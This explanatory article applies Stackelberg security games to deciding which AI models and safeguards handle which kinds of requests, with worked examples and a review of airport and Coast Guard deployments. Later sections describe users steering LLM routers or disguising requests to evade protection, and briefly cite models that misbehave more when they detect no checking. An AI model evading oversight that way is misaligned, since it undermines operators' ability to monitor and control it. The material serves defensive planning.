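# Multi-stage security games for planning AI deployment

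## AI deployment as a game between a defender and an attacker

The operator of an AI service usually has several models to choose from. One may be capable but slow and expensive, while another is much faster and cheaper but makes more mistakes. A mistake in advice about a drug dose may do far more harm than one in a draft email, and some users want the service to fail. The operator cannot afford to send every request to the best model, so someone has to decide which model handles which kind of request.

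Hostile users look for weak spots, so their attacks shift when the operator changes its plan. If the operator moves the good model from coding to medicine, the attacks move to coding. Past failure rates therefore partly reflect the plan in place at the time and may not hold under a new one. This means the operator can't just estimate how often each model fails on each kind of request, multiply by the damage, and spend where that reduces losses most, as it could if failures were random.

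A security game is a mathematical model in which a defender spreads limited protection over several targets, and an attacker studies the defender's plan before choosing where to strike. American security agencies have used such games since 2007 to schedule police checkpoints, air marshals and patrol boats. In February 2026, Cheol Woo Kim, Davin Choo, Tzeh Yuan Neoh and Milind Tambe of Harvard University proposed using security games to decide which AI models handle which tasks. Tambe had helped develop the earlier scheduling systems.

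### The parts of a security game

*Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard definition of a security game, which starts with a set of targets and a smaller number of resources that can protect them. A target is anything the attacker can strike, such as an airport terminal, a flight or, in an AI service, a type of request. A pure strategy for the defender is one placement of the resources. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over placements, so the defender draws each day's placement at random, with probabilities chosen in advance. The mixed strategy determines each target's coverage, which is the probability that the target is protected when an attack comes.

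Each target carries four payoffs. Two belong to the defender, for an attack that meets protection and for an attack that does not, and two belong to the attacker for the same two cases. The defender always does better if the attacked target has cover, and the attacker always does better if it lacks cover. Nothing requires the attacker's gain to equal the defender's loss, though games in which it does (zero-sum games) are an important special case. If a target has coverage *c*, the defender's expected payoff from an attack on it is

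*c* × (payoff if covered) + (1 − *c*) × (payoff if uncovered),

and the attacker's expected payoff has the same form.

The defender moves first and commits to a mixed strategy. The attacker learns the probabilities but not which action the defender drew, and then picks one target. This order of moves makes it a Stackelberg game, with the defender as leader and the attacker as follower.

The usual solution is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, which consists of a coverage plan and a target that meet three conditions. No other target would give the attacker a higher payoff under that plan. If several targets tie, the attacker picks the one that is best for the defender. No other plan would leave the defender better off, given that the attacker would choose a target by the same rules.

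A small example from Sinha and colleagues shows why the tie-breaking condition matters and why theorists accept it, even though it sounds like wishful thinking. The defender has two resources, each of which can protect any one of four targets. The last two columns below follow from the payoffs and the equilibrium coverage.

| Target | Defender's payoff, covered / uncovered | Attacker's payoff, covered / uncovered | Coverage | Attacker expects | Defender expects |
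|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 / −1 | −1 / 1 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 2 | −1 / −2 | −4 / 2 | 0.33 | 0 | −1.67 |
| 3 | 0 / −3 | −4 / 4 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.50 |
| 4 | −2 / −10 | −5 / 10 | 0.67 | 0 | −4.67 |

The attacker is indifferent between all four targets, but the defender's expected loss is 0.50 if target 1 is attacked and more than nine times as much if target 4 is. The equilibrium assumes that the attacker chooses target 1. This is justified because the defender can induce that choice with very little extra loss. If the defender shifts three percentage points of coverage away from target 1 and gives one point to each of the other targets, the attacker expects 0.06 from target 1 and less than zero from any other, and so strictly prefers target 1. The defender's expected loss rises only from 0.50 to 0.53.

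That repair works only if the attacker knows the coverage to within a few percentage points and calculates correctly. An attacker who misjudges the odds slightly may still attack target 4. How much this matters depends on the game. In *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) studied the dog patrols at Los Angeles airport. They replaced the rule that breaks ties in the defender's favor with a random one, and then with the one worst for the defender, and the defender's payoff hardly changed. An AI operator should run the same check on its own payoffs before trusting the equilibrium value.

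The definition also assumes that payoffs depend only on which target the attacker hits and whether that target was covered at the time. Earlier events and events at other targets have no effect. This assumption keeps the game small enough to solve quickly, but much of the case for adding stages comes from situations where it is false.

### Why the defender gains by committing first

Announcing a plan to an enemy can be worth a lot. *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games* (Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues, 2012) shows this with its opening example, a game in which each player has two actions. The leader picks the row, the follower picks the column, and each cell gives the leader's payoff first.

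| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Suppose the players move at the same time. Up gives the leader more than Down whatever the follower does (1 against 0 if the follower plays Left, and 3 against 2 otherwise), so the leader plays Up. The follower can work this out and plays Left, so the leader gets 1.

If the leader commits to Down before the follower moves, the follower does better with Right, which gives it a payoff of 1 instead of 0, and the leader gets 2. Down is the worse row for the leader in every column, but committing to it doubles the leader's payoff because it changes what the follower does.

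A random commitment does better still. If the leader plays Up with probability *p*, the follower expects *p* from Left and 1 − *p* from Right, and is willing to play Right if *p* is at most ½. The leader then expects 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*, which reaches its maximum of 2.5 at *p* = ½. The follower is indifferent at that point, so the leader again needs the friendly tie-breaking rule to get 2.5. Without it, the leader can choose *p* just under ½ and get just under 2.5.

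The commitment has to be binding because once the follower has settled on Right, the leader would like to switch to Up and collect 3, and a follower who expects the switch will go back to Left. Letchford and colleagues also note that being able to commit to a mixed strategy never leaves the leader worse off than moving simultaneously would. Committing to a pure strategy can leave the leader worse off, and in a security game it is often disastrous. If a defender with one guard and two targets announces where the guard will stand, the attacker will go to the other target. If the defender places the guard at random, it can announce the probabilities without revealing where the guard will be.

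This applies to an AI service even if the operator publishes nothing. A persistent user can send many requests, compare the answers, and roughly work out which kinds of request are likely to get the weaker model. An operator who assumes that users will learn these odds plans for such a user from the start.

### The 2026 proposal

Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* that companies such as Cursor, Anthropic and OpenAI increasingly rely on multiple models with different abilities, reliability, speed and cost. In their deployment game, the defender allocates limited model capacity across targets. These targets are tasks, such as generating code or processing sensitive data, or whole fields, such as law and medicine. An attack is either a hostile prompt aimed at a task that a less capable model handles or a model failure. The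 operator would solve the game to decide which model, or team of models, to assign to each task, expecting attacks to occur where protection is weakest.

They do not write out the payoffs or define coverage for this deployment game, so anyone building one has to supply both. A request most naturally counts as covered when one of the stronger models handles it. Coverage of 0.5 for coding would then mean that half of all coding requests, drawn at random, go to a strong model. Unlike an uncovered airport terminal, which has no dog team at all, an uncovered request still gets an answer from some model, and that answer may well be adequate. With three or four models of different ability, the split into covered and uncovered is already too coarse, and the operator needs a payoff for each pairing of model and task.

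Kim and colleagues say the adversary can also be nature, in the sense of worst-case failures. This is more of a stretch, because a software fault does not study the allocation and choose the weakest point. Planning as though it did protects against the worst case, but it makes the operator guard against failures that were never likely. When they discuss auditing the human feedback used in training, Kim and colleagues defend the strong attacker as a conservative design principle, because a plan that holds up when part of it leaks will probably hold up in milder conditions. They concede that the assumption is very strong and that guarantees against weaker, more realistic attackers are worth working out. The conservative choice seems right to me for hostile users, who can easily probe the system, but planning around an average failure rate may serve the operator better when the concern is plain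 errors.

It makes sense to plan for the worst case with hostile users because they can probe for weaknesses with little effort. This reason doesn't apply to ordinary errors, which don't involve probing.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. Deployment plans have to work in real time and at large scale, which "may require moving beyond single-stage formulations toward multi-stage models" of a changing deployment. The true risk of each model on each task is often unknown, so the operator must learn it while the service runs. The range of tasks is vast and open-ended, unlike an airport's fixed list of terminals. Failures can be subtle or delayed, or can appear only when models interact. The payoffs may therefore shift quickly, and the operator has to learn them while optimising against them.

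The remark about stages conflates two problems, the need for speed and change over time. The need for speed is a reason to avoid extra stages, since a game with several stages is generally harder to solve than a game with one, but change over time is a reason to add them. An operator who needs an answer within a second and faces attackers who adapt from week to week has both problems, and fixing one can make the other worse.

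The proposal is a six-page position paper, published in the "Blue Sky Ideas" track of a conference on multi-agent systems in May 2026. It contains no experiments, no algorithm for the deployment game and no worked example, and it ends with a call for others to build empirical testbeds. Some machine-generated summaries wrongly credit it with empirical results, but it provides no evidence that security games make AI services safer.

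### Three meanings of "multi-stage"

The word "stage" causes trouble in this literature because people use it for three different things.

"Multi-stage" can mean several checks on one request. A filter that uses little compute screens every request, and a slower check that uses more compute examines those the filter flags. Los Angeles airport has similar rings of protection, where a traveller may pass a vehicle checkpoint, a police patrol and then passenger screening.

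"Multi-stage" can also mean several periods of operation. The operator runs one plan this week, sees what attackers did, and runs another next week, while the attackers also learn. Kim and colleagues refer to this as evolving deployment dynamics.

Finally, "multi-stage" can refer to the training, evaluation and deployment phases of a model's life. The same paper also uses the word this way when it describes the multi-stage structure of AI pipelines, and it proposes a separate security game for each phase. The defender would allocate audits of training feedback in the first game, reviewers before release in the second, and models to tasks in the third. These one-stage games form a multi-stage game only if something carries over from one to the next and affects the choices there.

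From here on, a multi-stage game means a game with several checks on one request, several periods of operation, or both. The phases of a model's life cycle are a separate subject.

### The record of one-stage games

The case for trying security games on AI leans heavily on their history elsewhere, so it is worth knowing what that history contains.

Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used ARMOR, the oldest of the fielded systems, since August 2007. According to An and Tambe's *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG) Basics and Application Overview*, the software selects which roads into the airport get a vehicle checkpoint and where dog teams patrol among the eight terminals. It allows for several types of attacker with different payoffs. IRIS has scheduled air marshals on international flights since October 2009, a much larger problem because each marshal must follow a feasible tour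 of flights. PROTECT has planned Coast Guard patrols in the port of Boston since April 2011 and later spread to other ports, including New York and Los Angeles.

ARMOR has the most thorough public evaluation. Taylor and colleagues calculated that three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule gave the police a higher expected payoff than six teams on a schedule that chose every option with equal probability. This calculation assumes that attackers have the payoffs the police estimated and respond optimally. Laboratory tests relax the second assumption. Paid volunteers played a game of pirates and treasure, choosing a target against a known or partly known defence, and ARMOR's schedules beat uniform randomisation in every condition. The volunteers were trying to win, but terrorists may choose targets differently.

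Evidence from the airport itself is much weaker. In January 2009 police found firearms in seven stops at ARMOR checkpoints, but Taylor and colleagues call such data "not conclusive". No one knows how many weapons got past the checkpoints. It is also hard to compare ARMOR with earlier practice, because the police had previously run a single checkpoint a day in a fixed, repeating order, and by the time of the evaluation they had a larger budget and ran several. Any unpredictable schedule might have produced a good part of the improvement over the repeating one.

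The gap is wider for the air marshals. According to *Aviation Security* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, the service cost about $800 million in fiscal year 2015. The agency responsible for it had no information on how well it deterred attacks, which officials described as one of its main purposes. Between 2018 and 2021, the agency studied how adversaries shift their plans in response to security measures, and GAO closed its recommendation as implemented. That work improved the method for studying deterrence, but it does not show how many attacks the marshals prevented, let alone how many their scheduling software did.

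GAO's *Federal Air Marshal Service* (2024) also cites a 2016 finding that the service had not considered risk when it first divided its annual resources between domestic and international flights. Even if a scheduler chooses well among international flights under such a division, the number of marshals available for them has been set without regard to risk. An AI operator makes the same mistake if it sets coding's share of a strong model's capacity out of habit and then optimises only which coding requests get that model.

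The U.S. Coast Guard's results are more encouraging, though they also concern patrols rather than attacks. The Coast Guard reports that testing in Boston eliminated patterns common in earlier patrol schedules and increased patrols around high-value infrastructure. *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard* (An, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2013) records that the service judged the deployment a success.

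Kim and colleagues also credit security games with saving the US government over $100 million, and cite two benefit-cost studies. One of these, *Retrospective Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies* (Farrow and von Winterfeldt, 2020), finds that analysts can value a relative gain in security without knowing the absolute level if they assume rationality. It also reports large uncertainties about how much risk the technologies removed. The $100 million figure is best read as an estimate that depends on a model.

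Organisations can run these games every day, their staff will accept the schedules, and the schedules are less predictable and better weighted towards valuable targets than the earlier ones. But nobody has been able to show whether fewer attacks followed.

The conditions of the infrastructure games also carry over only partly to AI deployment. An and Tambe describe those games as single-shot: the targets barely change for months, attacks are rare and carefully planned, one attack ends the game, and the defender does not use machine learning to update the plan. An AI service adds new models and uses all the time, and an attacker who fails loses little more than the time it takes to type another prompt. AI deployment looks more like computer security, which Sinha and colleagues describe as harder than physical security because the system under attack keeps changing, intrusions can go unnoticed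 for days or months, and some attacks are of kinds the defender has never listed.

An AI operator can test its defenses more easily than the airport police can. Taylor and colleagues contrast physical security with fraud detection, where attacks are frequent, firms have plenty of data on them, people can often tell afterwards which alarms were false, and a defender can try several strategies on live data. Much of this is also true of an AI service that keeps logs. The operator can apply a game-based plan to a random share of its traffic and a simpler rule to the rest, then compare the damage, which no airport could responsibly do with its checkpoints. Delayed and subtle failures will make the comparison less clear, and attackers may move from one group to the other, but the operator can still collect the kind of evidence that the airport, the air marshals and the Coast Guard never had.

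## Setting up and solving the one-stage game

Before an operator can try a game-based plan on part of its traffic, it has to define the game and solve it. It sorts requests into targets, decides what counts as covering a request, estimates how much harm an attack on each target would do, works out how much coverage its resources allow, and then computes the plan. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the targets and estimating the losses, and the computation is easy by comparison.

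### A three-task example

Suppose a service answers questions about medicines, writes code and drafts emails. A request counts as covered when the strong model handles it. The operator loses 10 from an attack on an uncovered medicine request, 6 for code and 2 for email, and loses nothing if the request is covered. The attacker gains whatever the operator loses. The strong model can cover one task on average, so the three coverage probabilities add up to at most 1.

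If the operator puts all its capacity on medicines, the attacker targets code and the loss is 6. An even split is worse because the attacker then targets medicines, which are uncovered two-thirds of the time, and the expected loss is 6.67.

The general way to find the best plan is to solve one linear programme for each target the attacker might choose. A linear programme is an optimisation problem whose goal and constraints are all linear, and standard software solves it quickly. For each target, the operator finds the plan that maximises its own expected payoff from an attack there, provided that no other target gives the attacker a higher expected payoff and total coverage stays within capacity. It then keeps whichever of these plans gives it the highest expected payoff. *Continuation-Adjusted Full-Support Indifference in a Feedback Stackelberg Attacker-Defender Attrition Game* (Iqbal,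 Chappell and Abbott) credits this method to a 2006 paper by Conitzer and Sandholm.

Write *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ for the coverage of medicines, code and email. The programme for medicines minimises 10(1 − *c*₁), subject to

10(1 − *c*₁) ≥ 6(1 − *c*₂), 10(1 − *c*₁) ≥ 2(1 − *c*₃), *c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃ ≤ 1.

Extra coverage on medicines lowers the loss until code becomes just as attractive to the attacker. The operator can raise medicines' coverage furthest before this happens by giving code all the remaining capacity, so *c*₂ = 1 − *c*₁. The two targets are then equally attractive when 10(1 − *c*₁) = 6*c*₁, which gives *c*₁ = 0.625 and an expected loss of 3.75. The programme for code gives the same plan and loss. The programme for email has no solution, because the attacker would choose email only if medicines had coverage of at least 0.8 and code at least 0.67, which together exceed the capacity.

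| Task | Loss if uncovered | Coverage | Expected loss if attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 10 | 0.625 | 3.75 |
| Code | 6 | 0.375 | 3.75 |
| Email | 2 | 0 | 2.00 |

*Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) gives a shortcut based on the observation that coverage is wasted on any target the attacker would not have chosen anyway. The algorithm ranks targets by the attacker's payoff when they are uncovered, and covers the top one until it is no more attractive than the second. It then covers both, in the ratio that keeps the attacker indifferent between them, until they are no more attractive than the third, and so on. It stops when capacity runs out or some target's coverage reaches 1.

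In the example, medicines need coverage of 0.4 to bring the attacker's payoff down from 10 to 6, which leaves 0.6. Bringing both medicines and code down to 2 would take 1.47 in all, more than the 1 available, so email gets no coverage. The remaining 0.6 is split between medicines and code in the ratio 1/10 to 1/6, which adds 0.225 to medicines and 0.375 to code. The totals, 0.625 and 0.375, match those from the linear programmes.

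A single equation gives the same answer. For the attacker to expect *v* from a target with uncovered loss *L*, the target's coverage must be 1 − *v*/*L*. Setting the coverages of medicines and code to sum to 1 gives *v* = 3.75. Including email would give *v* = 2.61 and an email coverage of −0.30, which is impossible. Iqbal and colleagues state more generally that when coverage always hurts the attacker, the operator can make all targets equally attractive only if the resulting *v* is no higher than the smallest uncovered payoff.

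The attacker may also choose not to attack. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (Xu, 2016) represents this choice as a dummy target. If the effort and accounts lost in an attempt are worth 4 to the attacker, they outweigh the expected gain of 3.75, and the plan deters the attack.

### Choosing the targets

A useful target is a group of requests that the operator can recognise before answering and that an attacker could deliberately choose. Attacks within the group should also do roughly the same damage. No ready-made list meets these conditions, but the headings in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report on two models, are a reasonable place to start. They include health, mental health, users under 18, images, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules) and prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads). These headings mix subjects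 with kinds of user and methods of attack, and one request can fall under several. The operator has to turn them into groups that don't overlap and add a catch-all group for everything nobody thought of. The catch-all probably needs an above-average loss, since any new kind of attack will fall into it.

Coarse groups hide the requests where an attack would do the most damage. Suppose the loss of 6 for code is an average, and the loss would be 4 for four-fifths of coding requests and 14 for the rest, which touch live payment systems. An attacker who knows this targets the payment systems. With coverage of 0.375, the operator's expected loss is then 8.75, more than twice what it planned for.

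An average can hide large differences between groups, as with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Classifiers screen requests to this model and send some of them to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved none of these fallbacks. But *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article on outside tests of the model, reports fallback rates that varied by benchmark and reached 100% on ProgramBench. Attackers' requests, like benchmark questions, aren't typical traffic, so their fallback rate may also differ from the average.

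Finer groups also have drawbacks. Each one contains fewer past cases from which to estimate losses, and the classifier makes more mistakes when it has to tell similar groups apart. A sensible rule is to split a group only when its parts differ enough to change the plan.

Tools make it harder to separate targets. Kim and colleagues point out that many tasks have several steps, and that it is unclear how to represent the resulting weaknesses as targets. Suppose the email assistant can also place orders through the medicines tool without passing through that tool's usual protection, and half of all successful attacks on email also cause the medicines loss. The true loss for email is then 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7. The original plan gives email no coverage, so the operator loses 7. The corrected plan covers medicines, code and email at 0.51, 0.19 and 0.30, which reduces the loss to 4.88. Adding the losses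 a task can lead to onto its own loss works as long as the chains are short and known. But a one-stage game can't represent cases where the right protection for one step depends on what happened in an earlier step.

### Deciding what counts as covered

Kim and colleagues treat the less capable models as the weak points. That fits attacks that try to make a model fail, such as tricking it into bad medical advice, but not attempts to get dangerous help, where a more capable model can do more damage. Fable falls back to a less capable model for this reason. According to the launch text that Interconnects quotes, requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry go to Opus 4.8. If an operator defined coverage as "the strongest model answers" for every target, coverage would increase the risk at some of the most dangerous targets instead of reducing it.

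Protection can also be added without changing the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. In those fields, the safeguards and the vetting count as coverage. For other targets, coverage might be a second model that checks the answer or a person who reviews it.

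With more than two levels of protection, the operator chooses what share of each task's requests gets each level. The expected loss from an attack is the average of the losses under each level, weighted by those shares. This loss is still linear in the shares, so the method of solving one linear programme per target still works.

An operator can easily overestimate how much a second check helps. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to 10% of hostile requests, and the checker misses 10% of dangerous answers in general tests. If that miss rate held for this model, 1% of hostile requests would produce a dangerous answer that the checker misses. But if the two models learned from much the same data, they may share blind spots, and the checker might miss half of this model's dangerous answers, which would raise the figure to 5%. The operator should therefore test the checker on the first model's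 actual failures and use that miss rate in the payoffs.

If shared blind spots mean that an attack on a covered medicines request still causes a loss of 4, the best plan raises coverage of medicines from 0.625 to 0.83. Coverage there is now less effective, so it takes more of it to make medicines as unattractive a target as code. The expected loss rises to 5. Keeping the original plan would raise it to 6.25.

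Shared weaknesses cause a second problem, which the game doesn't model. The expected loss from one attack depends only on the target attacked, so the operator gains nothing by using different kinds of protection on different targets. If a single trick defeats the strong model in both medicines and code, every covered request becomes uncovered at once. An operator that worries about this has to require some variety itself and accept a slightly higher expected loss.

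### Estimating the losses

If code is more dangerous than the operator thought, the attacker switches to code. The table compares the operator's results under the plan it made for a loss of 6 with the results it could have achieved by planning for the correct loss.

| True loss for code | Loss under the original plan | Lowest possible loss | Best coverage (medicines / code / email) |
|---|---|---|---|
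| 4 | 3.75 | 2.86 | 0.71 / 0.29 / 0 |
| 6 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 0.625 / 0.375 / 0 |
| 8 | 5.00 | 4.44 | 0.56 / 0.44 / 0 |
| 12 | 7.50 | 5.45 | 0.45 / 0.55 / 0 |

If the operator underestimates a loss, the plan's guarantee no longer holds. With a true loss of 8, the operator loses a third more than it expected. Overestimating never causes this, which is a reason to round up, but here overestimating by 2 forgoes 0.89, while underestimating by 2 forgoes only 0.56. Any estimate below 3.75 for email leaves the plan unchanged, so the operator can focus on the two larger estimates.

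An operator that can only give a range for each loss can solve the game using the top of every range. If the loss for code could be anywhere from 4 to 8, using 8 guarantees a loss of at most 4.44. *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty* (2013) develops a more general method for games where the attacker's payoffs are uncertain and differ from the defender's. It finds the plan with the best worst case over all payoffs within the ranges. In simulated games, plans made as if the average payoffs were exact did very poorly, while allowing for the ranges left the defender only slightly worse off when the original estimates were right. But the method requires the defender to know its own losses, which an AI operator often doesn't.

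The operator can model the attacker's motives separately from its own losses, but the plan then depends on judging those motives correctly. Suppose attackers value code at 8, medicines at 4 and email at 2, while the operator's losses stay at 6 for code, 10 for medicines and 2 for email. The best plan then covers medicines with probability 0.33 and code with probability 0.67, and the operator expects to lose only about 2, because the attacker can be steered to code. If the operator has misjudged the attacker, who in fact wants to do harm, the attacker chooses medicines and the expected loss is 6.67. The original zero-sum plan limits the expected loss to 3.75 whatever the attacker wants. The zero-sum game is therefore the better default for a service whose attackers range from bored teenagers to organised criminals, at least until there is good evidence about them.

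Operators can also change the payoffs rather than the coverage. According to an Anthropic help page, the company bills users for certain blocked requests to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. These include requests that its biology classifiers stop before the model produces any output. In the game, this billing lowers the attacker's payoff from a covered target.

Payoffs are hardest to set for rare, severe losses. Kim and colleagues want evaluations to reflect such tail risks rather than average error, and call defining suitable payoffs a central technical challenge. Testing gives only limited help. If 1,000 test requests produce no dangerous answer, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a harm assigned a loss of 5,000, the expected loss per attack is therefore between 0 and 15. The task warrants no coverage if the expected loss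 is 0, but it is the most important target in the example if the expected loss is 15. This range also assumes that attackers send requests like those in the test, but in practice they would search for ones that work. For a handful of such tasks, it is probably wiser to require full protection by rule and use the game to allocate the remaining capacity.

### Stating the capacity limit

The standard game assumes that every target takes the same capacity to cover, but in an AI service the capacity needed depends on traffic. The operator can't tell which questions about medicines are attacks, so to cover half of the attacks it has to send half of all medicines questions to the strong model, nearly all of them from ordinary users. The capacity limit should therefore apply to the sum, over all tasks, of coverage multiplied by share of traffic.

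The mix of requests can change the best coverage completely. Suppose the strong model can handle 20% of all requests. If medicines make up 10% of traffic, code 30% and email 60%, the best coverage is 0.67 for medicines, 0.44 for code and 0 for email, and the expected loss is 3.33. If the shares for medicines and email are swapped, the same capacity covers only a third of medicines questions and nothing else, and the expected loss is 6.67. The calculation needs a similar adjustment when requests differ in length or in the computing they need, and when the reviewers are human, since a pharmacist can't usually check code. Kiekintveld and colleagues extend their method to resources that can cover only some targets.

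### Putting the plan into a router

Operators already choose between models request by request. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chooses in real time between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools needed and the user's stated intent, such as an instruction to think hard. Smaller models take over once users reach their usage limits. OpenAI planned at the time to combine these abilities in a single model, but in *A model guide for the GPT-6 family* (2026) it still offers different models for different kinds of work and advises customers to match the model to the workload.

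A typical router differs from a coverage plan in two ways. First, as *RerouteGuard* (2026) explains, the router estimates the probability that a strong model would give a better answer than a weak one, and an adjustable threshold on that estimate sets the balance between cost and quality. This leaves out how much damage a bad answer would do. Second, a fixed threshold sends the same request to the same model every time. This is a pure strategy in the game, and a user who finds a wording that reaches the preferred model can keep using it. To implement a coverage of 0.625, the operator has to assign each request to a target and then make a random draw.

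The draw only helps if users can't tamper with the sorting. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, showed that users often can. They steered various open-source and commercial routers towards the stronger model, with or without inside knowledge of the router, and without lowering the quality of the answers. This uses up capacity that the plan had set aside for other requests. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) also warns of the opposite problem, that an adversary may look for requests whose difficulty the router underrates. It adds that a router's past decisions can bias the data used to retrain it, and that attackers may be able to exploit this.

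The coverage an attacker meets therefore differs from the coverage the operator sets. Suppose attackers can pass off a medicines question as an email one time in ten. Real coverage of medicines falls from 0.625 to 0.56, and the expected loss rises from 3.75 to 4.38. If half of the disguises work, the loss is 6.88, which is higher than the loss from covering only medicines with a router that nobody can fool. The operator should have hostile testers measure coverage while trying such disguises, then solve the game again with the measured values.

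Some user influence is deliberate. According to Anthropic's help page, users of Fable can turn off automatic switching. A blocked request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the request or send it to a less capable model. This is compatible with a coverage plan as long as every option offered is acceptable for that target.

### Accidents are not attackers

Kim and colleagues propose using the same game for ordinary failures by treating nature as the adversary. The resulting plan can be weak against a deliberate attacker. In the three-task example, suppose logs show that 5% of accidental failures happen in medicines, 15% in code and 80% in email, where the weak model often gets names and dates wrong. If these shares stay the same whatever the operator covers, fully covering email prevents the most damage from accidents but leaves medicines open to an attacker.

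| Coverage (medicines / code / email) | Loss per attack | Loss per accident | Average loss if 15% of incidents are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625 / 0.375 / 0 | 3.75 | 2.35 | 2.56 |
| 0 / 0 / 1 | 10.00 | 1.40 | 2.69 |
| 0.4 / 0 / 0.6 | 6.00 | 1.84 | 2.46 |

Against pure accidents, the game plan's loss is two-thirds higher than necessary. The operator can do better by minimising the average of the two losses, weighted by how common attacks and accidents are, which means solving one more linear programme. With these numbers, covering email alone is best if fewer than about 10% of incidents are attacks, the game plan is best above about 18%, and the compromise in the last row is best in between. Even a rough estimate of the share of attacks therefore helps the operator choose a plan.

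The worst-case approach is easier to defend for a new model, because the operator has no record yet of where it fails. It may also suit one kind of failure that looks like an accident. Kim and colleagues cite research in which models behave differently under evaluation than in real use. If a model misbehaves more when it detects that nobody is checking, its failures move towards the uncovered tasks, and past failure rates become as unreliable as they are for hostile users.

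## Deciding whether one stage is enough

An operator can solve the one-stage game again each week or plan several weeks together. Kim and colleagues suggest that AI deployment may call for joint planning, but they give no way to tell when it does. A useful starting point is a case where planning ahead gains nothing.

The operator can repeat the one-stage solution without adding to the total loss if four conditions hold: the periods share no budget, nothing that happens in one period changes the options or payoffs in another, no information arrives during play that would change the plan, and the attacker picks each period's target without regard to the other periods. The total loss is then a sum in which each term depends only on one period's coverage and attack, so the operator minimises the sum by minimising each term. The payoffs may differ between periods, as long as the operator knows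 them in time to solve the game again.

A service can depart from this case in five ways, and an operator can test for each before it builds anything larger.

### Capacity that can move between periods

In a two-period version of the three-task example, every loss doubles in the second period, say because the service gains a large group of vulnerable customers. The operator has two units of capacity to use over the two periods. If it uses one in each, the best coverage in both periods is 0.625 for medicines and 0.375 for code, and an attack causes a loss of 3.75 in the first period or 7.5 in the second. An attacker who can strike only once waits for the second period, and the operator loses 7.5.

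Moving capacity to the second period lowers the expected loss. As long as medicines and code are the only tasks worth covering, the expected loss is 3.75(2 − *x*) in a first period with capacity *x*, and 7.5*x* in the second period, which has the remaining capacity of 2 − *x*. The two losses are equal at *x* = 0.667, which leaves 1.333 for the second period. The attacker then gains nothing by waiting, and the expected loss falls to 5.

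If the attacker strikes in both periods, the operator has to minimise the sum of the two losses instead of the larger one. Each unit of capacity moved to the second period reduces the loss there by 7.5 and adds 3.75 to the loss in the first, so the operator should keep moving capacity until the second period has 1.467 units. Email is then as attractive to the attacker as the other two tasks. Any further capacity has to cover all three and would reduce the second-period loss by only 2.6 per unit, less than it would add to the first-period loss.

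| Capacity (first / second period) | Loss in first period | Loss in second period | Total if attacker strikes once | Total if attacker strikes in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 3.75 | 7.50 | 7.50 | 11.25 |
| 0.667 / 1.333 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.533 / 1.467 | 5.50 | 4.00 | 5.50 | 9.50 |

The right plan therefore depends on how often the attacker can strike, but guessing that number wrong makes the result only 0.5 worse here. Ignoring the second period makes it 2.5 worse if the attacker can strike once and 1.75 worse if the attacker can strike twice.

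Whether one stage is enough depends on how many times the attacker can strike before the defender can change plans. *What game are we playing?* (2018) includes a game in which a defender splits five resources, such as security analysts, between two targets at the start of the day. The attacker strikes once or twice and can switch targets between strikes, but the defender can't respond until the next day. The experiments test whether software can infer the targets' values from the defender's choices, so they don't measure how much a defender loses by ignoring the second strike.

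An operator can test for this condition by asking what happens to capacity it doesn't use. An idle hour on a rented server is lost, but money left under a monthly spending cap or a reviewer's unused overtime can be saved for later. If capacity can be saved, the operator should solve the one-stage game for each period and check whether an extra unit would do more good in one period than in another.

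However, the operator has to forecast the later period. If it moves capacity to prepare for losses doubling and they don't, a single strike causes a loss of 5, compared with 3.75 under an equal split. If the attacker knows in advance whether losses will double, moving capacity is better than an equal split only when the chance of doubling is above one in three.

### Outcomes that change later options

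A successful attack may cause a further loss later, such as when the attacker uses a stolen password or the model rereads a corrupted file. If the operator can't do anything about the later loss, it can add that loss to the task's own and doesn't need a second stage, as with the email assistant that could place medicine orders. For example, if attacks on code caused a further loss of 4, code's best coverage would rise from 0.375 to 0.5.

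A separate stage is useful when the operator would respond differently depending on what happened. If the operator could cancel the stolen password, or send every request from the affected customer to the strong model, the later loss would depend on that decision, and a single number could not represent it. To test for this, the operator can write down the best plan for next week if this week's attack succeeds and the best plan if it fails. If the two plans are the same, the operator can include the later consequences in the payoffs.

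Defences can also carry over from one period to the next, as when a software tool is repaired and stays repaired. A human check of one answer doesn't protect later answers. *Modeling cumulative defensive resource allocation against a strategic attacker* (2018) compares defenders who plan ahead with defenders who consider only the current period, with and without carry-over. When more of the defence carries over, the best plan can allocate less to already defended targets from the second period onwards and protect more targets overall. An operator that repeated its first allocation every period would keep putting resources into protection it already had.

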